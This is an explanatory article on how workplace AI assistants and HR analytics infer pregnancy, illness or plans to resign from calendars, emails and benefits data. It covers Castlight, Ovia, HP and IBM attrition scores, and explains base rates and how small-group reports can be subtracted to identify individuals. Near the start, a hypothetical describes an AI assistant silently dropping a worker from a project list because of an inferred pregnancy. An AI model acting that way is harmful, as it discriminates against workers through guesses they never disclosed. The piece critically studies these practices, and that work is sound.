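# Inference of sensitive traits from workplace data by personalizing AI systems

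## How work data can reveal private facts about a worker

Much of the software that people use at work now adapts to the individual. An assistant learns which emails a worker answers first, and a monitoring program learns her usual routine. The data these programs use can also reveal things she has never told her employer, such as an illness, a pregnancy or a search for another job.

In an ordinary hypothetical case, a woman in a company's finance department uses an AI assistant that can read her calendar, her messages and her searches of the company's internal website. Since January she has blocked out one weekday morning every four weeks, labeled only "appt", and she has asked the assistant to keep her free before ten. She turned down an August conference that she attends every year, told a colleague in a chat that she was off coffee, and looked up how long someone must work at the company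 before full parental pay begins. She has never written that she is pregnant, and each of these details has many other possible explanations, but together they suggest that she is. The assistant has a good reason to use some of them, since she asked it to keep her mornings free. But if her manager asks the same assistant who could run a project that starts in September, and it leaves her off the list because of the apparent pregnancy, its guess has affected her career even though nobody at the company set out to detect pregnancies.

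The worker's messages, calendar and searches are workplace data, meaning records that a person produces at work or that others produce about her. Such data also includes activity logs, absences, recordings and benefits claims. The assistant is a personalizing system, an AI system that keeps or builds information about a particular person and adapts its output to it. The pregnancy is an inferred trait, something a system estimates about a person from other data, possibly wrongly, and that the person did not state. The monthly appointments are a proxy, a harmless-looking variable that carries information about a sensitive trait because the two are correlated. Monthly appointments are associated with antenatal care, but also with orthodontic treatment.

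What a worker states differs from what a system observes and what it infers. If she tells the personnel department her due date, she has stated it at a time and to an audience she chose. The calendar entries are observations, and the pregnancy that affects the assistant's choice of project leaders is an inference. In practice, these categories can be hard to separate. Her remark about coffee was a statement to one colleague, but an assistant that reads the thread treats it as another observation. Once a system has written a guess into a profile ("likely to be away in the autumn"), the next program to read that profile may be unable to distinguish the guess from a record.

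The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives its strictest protection to special category data, which include data concerning health. An employer may process such data only under one of a limited set of exceptions. European courts have had to decide how far the category covers information that a system has only inferred.

Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioral traits, such as their face, voice or typing rhythm. The GDPR treats them as special category data only when they are processed to identify someone.

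### From a record to a decision

It takes five steps for a record to affect a worker: data is collected, it is stored in a profile, something is inferred from it, the inference is disclosed to someone, and a decision is made based on it.

*Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides workplace monitoring into three types: physical tracking of workers (by camera, sensor or GPS), tracking of working time, and tracking of activity on digital tools, which covers keystrokes, documents, calls, emails and web use. Some tools also track voice, facial expression and heart rate continuously, according to *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025), a policy agenda from a US campaign group ("bossware" is critics' name for monitoring software). An assistant that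 reads a calendar also collects data, although nobody bought it to monitor workers.

Records become a profile when a system ties them to one person and keeps them. In an Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organize, described the result as "dossiers" that employers can use to punish workers or try to predict their behavior. Storage matters because most of the signals are weak on their own. A single morning appointment reveals almost nothing about a worker until stored records show that it was one of five, each four weeks apart.

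The system may express an inference as a number, such as a 70% chance that someone will resign within six months, or as a sentence in a summary. The inference may also appear only as a change in what the system recommends. The system does not need a stored profile, because a language model can draw such conclusions from a batch of text in a single reading.

An inference about a worker is disclosed when somebody learns of it. A score on a dashboard discloses it obviously, but the absence of the worker's name from a list of project leaders also discloses it if the manager wonders why the name is missing.

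A person or a program may make the final decision. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation on workplace monitoring, distinguishes "algorithmic management", where software produces risk scores or recommendations and a manager decides what to do with them, from solely automated decisions, in which no human plays a meaningful part. Algorithmic management can in effect become solely automated if the manager accepts every score without looking into it.

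The effect of an inference depends largely on who receives it. If only the worker does, the assistant may help her by reminding her of the deadline for a leave form, but the reminder may expose her if it appears while she is sharing her screen. A colleague may learn something by accident through a shared assistant or a meeting summary. A manager assigns projects and writes reviews, so an inference that reaches a manager can directly harm the worker. The personnel department legitimately holds some of this information already because it arranges sick pay and leave, but workers provided it for those purposes, not to help predict who might soon ask for leave.

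The vendor that supplies monitoring software, which workers may never think of, can also share their data. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reports that researchers who studied nine monitoring platforms logged 121 instances in which the platforms sent worker data to outside companies, including Meta. The study's website, at Northeastern University, reports that platforms shared workers' email data with up to six third parties. Data brokers sell services that match an email address to a name, a home address and a phone number, so a worker's profile can keep growing without the worker or the employer seeing it. In Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, the employment lawyer Michele Molè argues that bosses who install a monitoring app they cannot customize hand control of their employees' data to an outside company.

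### What employers want to know, and why workers might not tell them

Five traits matter most here: health, pregnancy, disability, mood and the intention to resign.

Illness costs an employer money through sick pay, cover for absences and, in the United States, often health insurance. A worker may fear that a diagnosis will hurt their chances of promotion, or may simply not want the office to know about it. An employer can legitimately use news of a pregnancy to plan for the worker's leave, but not to avoid having to give it. When the employer finds out also matters a great deal to the worker. Many people wait until the early risk of miscarriage has passed, because they cannot take back the announcement if the pregnancy ends.

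Disability is a less one-sided case, because an employer who knows about one may have a duty to adjust the job. It is up to the worker to weigh that help against the stigma. An employer who guesses learns of the disability without the worker having asked for an adjustment, and may do nothing useful about it.

Employers care about mood because customers can see it and because tired or distressed people have accidents. The Scientific American article describes an Australian mining company that used headbands that track brainwaves and reduced fatigue-related accidents to almost zero. Monitoring fatigue in a mine is narrow in scope and has an obvious safety purpose, but low mood in an office might come from depression, grief or a bad week, and the worker may want to keep any of these private. Monitoring people can also change what the employer is trying to measure. The same article describes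 a 2022 meta-analysis in which the management researcher Daniel Ravid pooled studies of more than 23,000 people. He found that every type of monitoring tended to raise stress, while the amount of monitoring had no correlation with performance.

An intention to resign, unlike the other four, may not be settled. People browse job advertisements for years and stay. Replacing a trained employee is expensive, so a manager warned that someone might leave can offer a raise, but can also stop investing in that person. Some workers who would have stayed might leave because a score led their manager to give the good work to others.

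### How often a flag is right

Vendors' accuracy figures can hide how often such an inference is wrong. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 20 are pregnant, and a system catches 80% of the pregnancies but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 16 pregnant workers and 49 others, so only about a quarter of the workers it flags are pregnant.

| | Pregnant | Not pregnant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
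| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The share of flagged people who really have the trait is the positive predictive value. Here it is 16 / (16 + 49), or about 25%. Three out of four people on the list are not pregnant. Yet the system classifies 947 of the 1,000 staff correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise accuracy of almost 95%. (A program that never flagged anyone would score 98%.)

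The cause is the base rate, the share of people who have the trait. When a trait is rare, even a small error rate among the many people without it can produce more false flags than correct ones. If the same system looked for a trait that 200 of the 1,000 staff have, perhaps leaving within a year at a company with high turnover, it would catch 160 of them and wrongly flag 40 of the other 800, and the positive predictive value would rise to 80%. For the rare trait, the system has to produce fewer false alarms. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of the staff who aren't pregnant, the pregnancy list would shrink to about 26 people, of whom 16, or about 62%, would be pregnant.

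A list with 25% precision can do harm even though most of the people on it are not pregnant. A flagged person is about twelve times as likely to be pregnant as the average employee, which gives a strong hint to a manager who wants to avoid paying for leave.

Each of the 16 correct flags takes away a worker's choice of when to disclose her pregnancy and to whom. If her manager then passes her over, she may struggle to prove that pregnancy was the reason, because officially nobody knew. The 49 people with false flags can lose the same projects even though they are not pregnant. People with a chronic illness and people in fertility treatment are likely to be overrepresented among them, because their records can resemble those of pregnant workers. To correct the error, they would have to reveal the illness or treatment that caused it. Most would never get the chance, because they would not know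 about the flag.

### How common monitoring is

Published figures on workplace monitoring range from about one worker in six to nine managers in ten, mostly because the surveys differ in who ran them, whom they asked and what they counted as monitoring.

*How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports a 2024 YouGov survey of 1,273 US workers, 69% of whom said they were subject to at least one form of electronic monitoring. In the same survey, 52% reported monitoring of their devices, 45% cameras, 37% productivity tracking and 27% location tracking. The paper also cites the American Job Quality Survey, which Gallup and several partners ran in early 2025 with 18,429 adults. That survey asked more narrowly about technology that monitors work performance. About 42% of employees reported at least a little of it, and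 another 17% were not sure. When the OECD surveyed managers, 90% of those in the United States said they used software to monitor workers at least in part. The OECD's definition was broad, ranging from tracking hours worked to monitoring the content of calls and emails, so the gap between 42% and 90% does not measure how many workers are monitored without knowing it. However, the 17% who were not sure suggest that workers underreport monitoring.

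The best European data on workplace monitoring come from the Joint Research Centre's 2024–25 survey of more than 70,000 workers in all 27 EU member states (European Commission, 2025). Automatic systems monitor the working hours of 37% of EU workers, and track cards record when 36% arrive and leave. Cameras monitor 14%, and about as many have their internet use monitored. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports that, in the same survey, 12% have their calls and emails monitored, where private facts are most likely to appear in plain words. When Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions, asked workers whether a computer program monitors their performance, 17% said it does to a large or some extent (*A new world of work*).

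British figures on workplace monitoring are less reliable. The UK government's consultation acknowledges that estimates run from 20% to 85%. It cites a rise from one employer in five in 2023 to one in three in 2025, but the later figure seems to come from a Chartered Management Institute poll of managers, while the earlier research, by the data protection regulator, drew at least partly on what workers suspected. Some of the rise may therefore come from surveying different groups. Management-Issues' *UK workplace surveillance study* (2025) reports that 36% of the more than 900 managers in the institute's poll said their organization monitors staff on site, and that checks on browser history and email content were among the most common methods.

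*Bossware Comes to California*, published in October 2026 by a coalition of research and labor organizations, names dozens of platforms and draws on the first-hand experience of 25 workers, in jobs from software engineering to janitorial work (Lansing, 2026, *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*). The director of one member organization said the secret tracking of workers' emotional states was among the most frightening things the coalition had learned. Twenty-five accounts can show that such tools are in use, but not how widely. In a telephone and online survey of 4,014 people in California, 38% of recent workers agreed that whoever they work for tracks how fast they work, 15% strongly and 23% somewhat (Mac, Yelin and colleagues, *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers*). The survey interviews ended in May 2023, more than three years before the coalition's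 report.

All of these figures describe data collection, which is only the first step. None of the surveys asked whether employers use the data to estimate health or pregnancy, and workers would be unlikely to know. The Joint Research Centre comes closest to measuring the later steps, with its finding that 9% of EU workers face both activity monitoring and automated evaluation, a combination typical of offices.

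Standard measures of harm may also miss the problem. Using the same EU data, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that physical tracking is associated with less autonomy and more intense work, while activity monitoring, which gathers messages and searches, has only modest or neutral associations with job quality. Activity monitoring may feel mild from day to day and still be the richest source of private facts.

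The surveys also leave out systems like the assistant in the finance department. The Joint Research Centre defines digital monitoring as collecting information to influence and manage the people it concerns. By that definition, an assistant that reads a worker's calendar to help her does not count as monitoring until a manager starts asking it questions. In the same survey, 30% of EU workers said they already use AI to do their jobs.

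## Predicting pregnancy from benefits data: Castlight in 2016

Castlight Health, a San Francisco company, ran an app in which employees of clients such as Walmart and Time Warner could look up doctors and track their health spending. In 2016 it was already selling employers a new service, Castlight Action, which used the employees' insurance data to estimate who would soon need which kind of care, including who might be about to have a baby. The finance department's assistant made the same kind of guess from a calendar instead of medical records.

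*The challenges of data privacy, health engagement, and employee benefits* (Benz, 2016) quotes the Wall Street Journal's description of the method from that February. Castlight's software scanned insurance claims for women who had stopped filling birth-control prescriptions, and the company's own app for women who had made fertility-related searches. It combined these signals with the woman's age and the ages of any children she had, and calculated how likely she was to become pregnant soon. Castlight's Eric Mann told Employee Benefit News, a trade publication, that when a woman with a young child stops renewing her birth control, that is "probably a good indication that she's going to have another baby." His example covered employees' spouses as well as employees. The wider service also used medical and dental claims, demographic data and what Castlight called social data. *These Healthcare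 Data Companies Earn Millions by Making Employees Healthier* (2016), an article reposted by 7wData, lists further signals for pregnancy, including the woman's ZIP code, the doctors she had visited and any prescription for prenatal vitamins.

A woman may stop filling a prescription because she has switched to an implant, had side effects or separated from her partner. The other signals make those explanations less likely but do not rule them out. Castlight's managers also spoke of women "considering pregnancy", so the software was estimating intention as much as pregnancy itself and could flag a woman who was not yet pregnant.

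The retailer Target had run a similar project, described in a 2012 New York Times article, to predict from purchases which of its customers were pregnant. The article's best-known anecdote is about a father who learned that his teenage daughter was pregnant because Target had sent her coupons for baby items. Siegel (2020), in *When Algorithms Infer Pregnancy or Other Sensitive Information About People*, considers the anecdote possibly apocryphal and argues that, even if it happened, the process the Times described makes coincidence a likelier explanation for the coupons than prediction. Journalists have kept repeating the story, including Zarya (2016), who retells it without expressing doubt while explaining Castlight in *Employers Are Quietly Using Big Data to Track Employee Pregnancies*.

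Castlight's managers give no error rate in these accounts. The low precision that rare traits produce, as in the 1,000-person company above, would be a problem here too. But precision is an average over everyone flagged, and the predictions can be much more accurate for the people ranked highest. In a hypothetical case from Siegel, 2% of a store's female customers aged 18 to 40 are pregnant. Only 6% of the large group that a model flags are pregnant, but 92% of those in the top 0.1% of its ranking are.

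### What the worker saw and what the employer saw

When the software flagged a woman, Castlight began sending her emails or in-app messages with tips on choosing an obstetrician or other prenatal care. If the guess was wrong, she could opt out of similar messages. Her employer could edit the wording in advance without knowing who would receive it.

The employer saw only the size of each group. In The Verge's *Big data knows if you're pregnant* (2016), Alka Tandon, who led work on the product, gave the example of a workforce in which 2,000 people were considering back surgery, 1,500 were at risk of diabetes and 460 were considering pregnancy. Personnel managers could then decide whether to have Castlight send a campaign to one of these groups. Castlight did not report groups of fewer than 40 people. Tandon said the company would have to build a completely different product for employers to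 see individuals.

Benz, a benefits consultant whose firm had once worked for Castlight, rightly objected that bosses got no alert when an employee quit the pill. Some of the coverage missed this, and the web address of a New York Magazine article still suggested that they might get one, even after the magazine had changed the headline. Castlight itself could identify the women, however, and Zarya reports that employees who opted in to its services also gave it permission to share data with their employer. The defense that employers saw only group figures therefore depended on how Castlight designed its reports and whether it kept to that design.

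Critics also disagreed with Castlight about whether HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applied. Nicolas Terry, a law professor at Indiana University, told Zarya that it did not, because searches and insurance claims do not necessarily count as protected health information. Castlight said it handled employees' data under HIPAA and complied fully. For claims that come from a health plan, Castlight's position looks stronger. But HIPAA protects individual records, so it is little help if an employer can work out a person's status from group totals.

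### What a minimum group size stops

Terry thought employers could do that. He said reporting in groups did so little to hide people that "you might as well put employees' pictures on a bulletin board." That is an exaggeration for a group of 460 at a large company. A minimum of 40 prevents the most obvious kind of exposure, in which a manager with a team of 12 learns from a report that one of them is considering pregnancy, but it does much less against someone who can compare two reports.

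Suppose a division has 600 women enrolled in the service, and the March 1 report shows 43 of them considering pregnancy. During March one woman transfers in and nobody leaves. The personnel department knows who she is because it arranged the transfer.

| Report | Women enrolled | Considering pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 600 | 43 |
| April 1, if the software has not flagged the newcomer | 601 | 43 |
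| April 1, if it has flagged her | 601 | 44 |

Both reports exceed the minimum of 40 and neither contains a name, but subtracting one count from the other gives the newcomer's status, provided that nobody else's has changed. Over a month in a group of 600, somebody else's status probably would change, so a rise from 43 to 44 might be only a hint. A manager who can filter the data could remove that uncertainty by running two reports on the same day, one for the whole division and one for everybody who joined before March. The two groups differ by one woman, so any difference in the count must come from her.

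Totals can also expose a group that the rule was supposed to hide. If a report shows 460 women considering pregnancy across a company, and 210, 140 and 85 in three of its four divisions, a reader can work out that the fourth has 25, even though its line is blank.

These calculations require repeated reports or fine filters. Castlight Health's *Complete Services Description*, an older list of what its customers could buy, describes a dashboard that benefits staff can open at any hour and filter. It requires a minimum number of users only for "certain reports". It does not list the dashboard's filters, so it does not show that anyone could have singled out one woman. Neither Terry nor the other legal critic Zarya interviewed pointed to an employer who had done so. A vendor can make subtraction harder by refusing reports on groups with almost the same members, or by adding random noise to every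 figure, as in differential privacy.

No minimum group size protects workers from a decision about the whole group. James Hodge, a law professor at Arizona State University, described to Zarya a hypothetical employer that expects 15% of its female staff to become pregnant and learns that the figure is closer to 30%. The employer might decide to hire fewer women, and it would not need any names to do so. Hodge argued that opting out would not protect anyone either, since an employer can extrapolate from a sample of those who opted in.

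### Pregnancy apps as a staff benefit

Castlight had to infer pregnancies from other records, but some employers later paid for apps in which women recorded them directly. The best-documented is Ovia, an app for tracking fertility, pregnancy and early parenthood. The Tyler Morning Telegraph's *Tracking your pregnancy on an app may be more public than you think* (2019), a shortened version of a Washington Post article, describes Diana Diller, an event planner at the video-game company Activision Blizzard. Every night she logged details such as her medications, mood and sex drive, and her employer gave her a dollar a day in gift cards for using the app. The company could see how many workers using Ovia had had high-risk pregnancies or premature births, and which medical questions they had researched most.

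The longer version of the article, Harwell's *The pregnancy-tracking app Ovia lets women record their most sensitive data*, adds that employers could see users' average age, their current trimester, how long they had taken to conceive and when new mothers planned to return to work. Ovia showed an employer results only after a minimum number of users had enrolled, and its contracts prohibited employers from trying to identify anyone. About 50 of Activision Blizzard's roughly 5,000 US employees were tracking pregnancies at any one time. With a minimum of 40, like Castlight's, the company could have seen figures for all 50 together, but hardly any smaller group, such as one office, would have been large enough.

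*Activision Blizzard Wants To Know How Its Employees' Pregnancies Are Going* reports that Ovia told Kotaku employers saw "percentage-based" figures. In a small group, percentages can still reveal one person's information. If 10 of 50 users have high-risk pregnancies, the report shows 20%. When one more woman enrolls, the rounded figure rises to 22% if her pregnancy is high-risk and stays at 20% if it is not. In a group of 1,000, she would move the figure by about a tenth of a point, and rounding would usually hide the change.

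Ovia also shares data about individual workers. Its help page on data sharing says that, if a worker consents, Ovia gives a summary of the health data she has tracked to employers with care management teams, which contact workers about their health. Ovia says it never shares data for employment purposes. A worker who refuses the sharing that Ovia asks for keeps the free app but loses the premium features, including unlimited health coaching. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US job discrimination law, once proposed a similar exception, according to KFF Health News' *Wellness In The Workplace*. Under the proposal, wellness programs could give employers only aggregated data unless the employer needed individual data to administer its health plan. In both cases, the worker has to trust that the people who run the health plan will not share her data with the people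 who decide on promotions.

Employers can still buy such products. Ovia now belongs to the diagnostics company Labcorp, and in 2025 it merged its pregnancy app into a single app that also covers fertility, menopause and general health. Ovia Health's *Reflecting on 2025* promises health plans and employers earlier identification of risks and "more holistic population insights". Its privacy policy, last updated in December 2024, lists employee ID numbers among the data it collects from members with a sponsored account, and pregnancy trimester and fertile window among the data it infers. Ovia Health's *Data privacy FAQ*, updated in February 2026, says that the free version shares tracked health data only with contractors that provide support services. The FAQ refers users of the sponsored version to separate terms. Castlight now says that it gives employers no protected health information, although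 its *Platform Privacy FAQ's* allows it to send de-identified data to an employer's health plan.

The market is still growing. In October 2026, Kindbody, which provides fertility benefits through employers, partnered with Babyscripts to add digital tracking, including of blood pressure, during and after pregnancy, as Pennic (2026) reports in *Kindbody and Babyscripts Team Up to Eliminate Point-Solution Fatigue in Maternity Benefits*.

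### Earlier care and the risk of discrimination

The argument for these services is that a woman who hears about prenatal care early, from a source that knows her insurance, will get better care at lower cost. Many workers plausibly miss help they are entitled to. Benz cites a poll in which 43% of Americans had not used any health program from their employer or insurer in the past year, and the most common reason for not using the programs more was that they did not seem relevant. (The poll came from Accolade, a client of Benz's firm.) A well-timed message might solve that problem, but the poll does not show that Castlight's messages led anyone to see a doctor sooner.

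Ovia has claimed more specific results, including a 30% reduction in premature births. A spokeswoman told Harwell that this figure came from the company's internal return-on-investment calculator, which actuaries at two insurers had reviewed favorably. In 2020, the insurer Harvard Pilgrim Health Care told employers in its *Ovia Health Program FAQ* that Ovia was "proven" to reduce medical spending, and cited a report on Ovia's claims data and two briefings. Judging by their titles, the journal papers the FAQ lists as evidence of better health are mostly about screening, patients' perceptions and predicting complications from app data. Activision Blizzard credited its wellness programs with saving about $1,200 per employee a year, but that figure covered several other services as well as Ovia. Its benefits chief also said that nearly 20 women with infertility diagnoses had conceived since the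 company began offering the app, but there was no comparison group to show how many would have conceived without it.

The evidence of harm is also indirect. Employers do sometimes punish workers for being pregnant. AJMC, a managed-care journal, mentions an EEOC action against a Georgia cosmetics center for firing a new employee who had disclosed her pregnancy. Employers also notice what births cost. In 2014 AOL's chief executive, Tim Armstrong, defended cuts to retirement benefits by pointing to the medical bills of two employees' "distressed babies", a group far smaller than any vendor's minimum group size. Neither case involved predictive software, and no documented case shows an employer using Castlight's or Ovia's figures against a worker, though such a case would be hard to detect.

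Most of the health benefit comes from the message to the worker, and the vendor can send that without telling the employer how many women are trying to conceive. An employer can reasonably want to know whether staff use a service it pays for, but a count of users is enough for that. The sociologist Karen Levy asked the Post's reporter what good reason an employer could have for knowing how many of its workers have high-risk pregnancies: "So they can put more brochures in the break room?" Ovia's chief executive replied that employers need the data to judge whether their workers' health is improving. An insurer or an outside researcher could judge that without giving the employer a running count of its workers' pregnancies.

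## Predicting who will resign: HP, IBM and later systems

A worker's plan to resign may not be recorded anywhere, unlike a pregnancy, which leaves traces in insurance claims. Employers who want early warning use an attrition risk score, an estimate of how likely an employee is to resign within a set period. Vendors often call this "flight risk".

### How a score is made

To predict who will resign, an analyst takes the records of everyone the company employed a year ago and labels each person as having resigned or stayed. She adds facts that the company knew at the time to each record, such as pay, the date of the last promotion and days absent. *The Dangers of Using Predictive Analytics to Gauge Employee Flight Risk* (2020), from SHRM, the US association for personnel managers, also lists engagement at work, changes in performance ratings, commuting time and activity on LinkedIn. Ian Cook,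 a vice president at the Canadian vendor Visier, told SHRM in 2021 that the company uses hundreds of variables, including how often a worker's manager has changed in the past 12 months. Some systems also use patterns in the messages people send.

A program then looks for combinations of these facts that separate the leavers from the stayers. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, gives each variable x a weight b, computes z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and converts it into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If the weight on years since the last promotion were 0.3, each additional year without one would multiply a worker's odds of leaving by e^0.3, or about 1.35. The analyst applies the model to current staff, giving each person a score between 0 and 1. Someone chooses a threshold, perhaps 0.6 or the highest-scoring tenth, and managers receive a list of the workers above it.

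Researchers often judge such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen leaver has a higher score than a randomly chosen stayer. Suppose two leavers score 0.8 and 0.4, and three stayers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The leaver scores higher in five of the six possible leaver-stayer pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The AUC does not depend on the threshold or on how many people leave, so it does not show how many of the people on a manager's list will leave.

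### HP's Flight Risk scores

Hewlett-Packard (HP) had one of the first well-documented systems. Siegel, who also doubted the Target anecdote, describes it in INFORMS's *Predictive Analytics* (2013). In 2011 two HP analysts in Bangalore, Gitali Halder and Anindya Dey, assembled two years of data on salaries, raises, job ratings and job rotations, and marked who had quit. They then trained a model on this data to produce a Flight Risk score. According to Siegel, HP assigned a score to each of its more than 330,000 workers.

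The 40% of staff with the highest scores included 75% of those who would quit, almost twice as many as a random 40% would. Siegel gives no AUC, but if 10% of staff quit, these figures imply an AUC of about 0.7 or somewhat higher. But in a company of 1,000 where 100 quit, the 400 people with the highest scores would include only 75 who quit and 325 who stayed, a positive predictive value of 19%.

HP restricted the scores to a few high-level managers. "The employees are not aware of this model," said Halder, who added that HP meant it to make people less likely to leave, not to penalize them. Managers used the report and "the story it tells for each of their employees" to make decisions, but Siegel gives no example of what a manager did for a particular person.

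HP credited the scores with helping to reduce turnover in a team of about 300 people who handled salespeople's pay. Turnover had been 20% in some regions, and it fell to 15%. Even if those rates applied to the whole team, that would mean 45 departures a year instead of 60, a drop that could be partly or wholly chance. Unusually high turnover in a team also often falls on its own.

HP's estimate of $300 million in savings assumed companywide use of a system that was still a pilot, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Predictive Analytics World's *HP Piloted Program to Predict Which Workers Would Quit*. Other employers were already trying the idea, and Siegel told CBS News' *Should you predict which employees will quit?* that such programs were becoming more common at large organizations.

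### IBM's claim of 95% accuracy

In 2019 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said on CNBC that the company could predict with 95% accuracy which employees were likely to leave in the next six months. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reported that the tool weighed thousands of factors, including job tenure, recent promotions and comparisons of pay inside and outside the company. It then prompted managers to act before an employee had thought of leaving. IBM used it on its own workforce of about 350,000 and sold it to clients.

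IBM made the claim without revealing its algorithms, as Fisher College of Business' *Is Artificial Intelligence Replacing HR Soon?* points out. To judge it, an outsider would also need to know what share of IBM's staff left in six months. If it was 5%, a program that flags nobody, like the one in the pregnancy example, would also be 95% accurate. Each of the three systems below makes predictions about 1,000 people, 50 of whom leave, and is wrong about 50 people.

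| System | People flagged | Leavers caught | Stayers wrongly flagged | Leavers missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 95% |
| Flags a few | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 95% |
| Flags many | 90 | 45 | 45 | 5 | 95% |

Exactly half the people on the list are leavers, however long it is, because with the total fixed at 50 mistakes, each leaver caught means one stayer wrongly flagged. Such a list would still be ten times better than names picked at random. The claim would be more impressive if 10% of IBM's staff left every six months. Flagging nobody would then be only 90% accurate, and a system with 95% accuracy would have to catch at least half the leavers and be right about at least two-thirds of the people it flagged.

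Helen Poitevin, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told SHRM in 2020 that she was skeptical of vendors' claims of 90% accuracy or better, and that 70% or 80% was generally what to look for. But at a company that loses 5% of its staff, a system with 80% accuracy makes four times as many mistakes as one that flags nobody, though its list might still be more useful.

The reasons people quit also change. SHRM's 2021 article argued that the pandemic had made remote work, mental health and control over one's working life more important to workers than they were when IBM made its claim. Visier keeps retraining its model to account for such changes, using staff behavior over a three-month window. Cook said that success meant keeping a worker who was likely to leave, not identifying a certain percentage of leavers. That standard is hard to fail, because a flagged worker who stays may have done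 so because of a raise or may never have planned to leave. To tell the difference, an employer would have to try to retain a randomly chosen half of the flagged workers and compare them with the other half.

### What email reveals before a resignation

Gloor, Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting Managerial Turnover through E-Mail Based Social Network Analysis*, examined 18 months of email from 866 managers at a global services company, 111 of whom left. They analyzed the senders, recipients, times and subject lines of the emails, but not the bodies. The strongest signal was closeness centrality, which is higher for people who are fewer steps away from everyone else in the email network. Managers who left had lower closeness. They also tended to reply after fewer messages from colleagues. For each additional message that colleagues typically had to send before a manager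 replied, the manager's odds of leaving were about 29% lower. The number of emails a manager sent and the average time taken to reply did not predict departure.

The leavers' behavior changed about five months before they left, although the company required only three months' notice. They wrote to more people directly and had to send more messages to get a reply. An employer with this data might therefore notice a plan to leave before the worker announced it. However, Gloor and colleagues fitted their models to all 866 managers and did not test them on anyone else, so the results give little indication of how well the method would predict new cases. They also write that leavers' emails are more emotional, but the correlation they report between emotional language and leaving is negative.

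Gloor also contributed to a larger study. Oliveira, Zylka and colleagues (2019), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall, Who Is Leaving of Them All*, trained a neural network on a year of email from 3,952 managers. Zylka (2024), in *A Social Network Analysis Approach to People Analytics*, describes their employer as an international consulting firm. The network was 80.0% accurate, found 84.4% of the leavers and was right about 74.5% of the people it flagged. Those three numbers are consistent only if about 45% of the test cases were leavers, whereas 13% of the managers in the 2017 study left. At that 13% rate, the same error rates would produce about 110 correct flags and 205 wrong ones among 1,000 managers, so about 35% of the flags would be correct.

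In *Enculturation Trajectories*, Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) measured how closely employees' language matched that of their colleagues, using the full text of 10.24 million emails that 601 employees of a US technology firm sent one another over five years. People who later quit adapted at first just as well as those who stayed, but about halfway through their time at the firm their language began to diverge from their colleagues'. An employer would find this pattern easier to see afterward than in advance, since the halfway point is known only once a worker leaves. The statistical model of resignations was also based on only 56 people who quit.

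Signals that predict resignations at one company may not predict them at another. Iorio, in *The Perils of Over Connection*, calls turnover very hard to predict and warns that top performers at the center of a workplace network face overload and burnout. By contrast, the leavers Gloor and colleagues studied were less central than their coworkers. At a Chinese company covered in the review *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019), work-related interactions predicted resignations better than social connections did.

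*Network Contagion in Financial Labor Markets* (2025) used a much larger data set, covering 121,883 finance professionals at 4,979 firms in Hong Kong. The stability of the firm and the behavior of peers predicted departures better than personal attributes did. A person's probability of leaving rose by 23% once 30% of their peers had left. Departures also became harder to predict over time.

### Language models and outside data

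Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Predict Employee Attrition?*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on a data set released by IBM, whose data scientists had invented its 1,470 employees. The model found 94% of the leavers, and 91% of the people it flagged were leavers, well ahead of older methods. The paper credits the model's ability to identify "subtle linguistic cues", but the data set contains no employee writing, only fields such as age, income and overtime. Because the records are invented, the result shows only that the model can find patterns in made-up data. Of the four other studies here that report both a sample and a result, two had at most 111 leavers to learn from.

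Newer models can predict who will resign without being trained on records of past resignations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tests whether models' explanations of their answers help predict their behavior, includes a question about a married woman aged 31–40 in an entry-level sales job, with low pay and at most two years at the company. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both answered that she would leave soon. GPT-5.2 stressed her short tenure, and Sonnet 4.5 her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. A manager could ask the same question about a real employee in seconds, but would not know how often such answers are wrong.

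People outside the company can make these predictions too. Liu and Ge (2025), in *Employee Turnover Prediction*, built a model that predicts departures across many firms and estimated how much it could save recruiters, who stand to gain when a worker leaves. hiQ Labs sold employers a product called Keeper, which used public LinkedIn profiles to identify staff at risk of being recruited away, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). Many workers would rather not draw attention to their profile updates. The court noted that about 20% of active LinkedIn users who updated their profiles in the year to July 2017 had used a setting that stops the site from notifying their contacts.

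In May 2022, Microsoft announced a classifier for its Purview compliance software that would detect messages in which someone explicitly expressed an intention to leave, on the grounds that departing staff might take data with them. Purview forwards matching messages to a designated reviewer (Neowin, *Microsoft Purview's new classifiers detect sexual harassment and more*). That July, Microsoft (2022) thanked customers for their feedback and dropped the classifier, but kept six others announced with it, including those for sabotage and money laundering.

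In October 2026 Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at the software company Qualtrics, said in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) that employers would predict who will leave much better if they combined data on behavior, survey answers and written comments. He said language models could now extract people's intentions from the comments. He also said employers should tell staff what data they collect and use it to improve working conditions.

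### Why the score is sensitive

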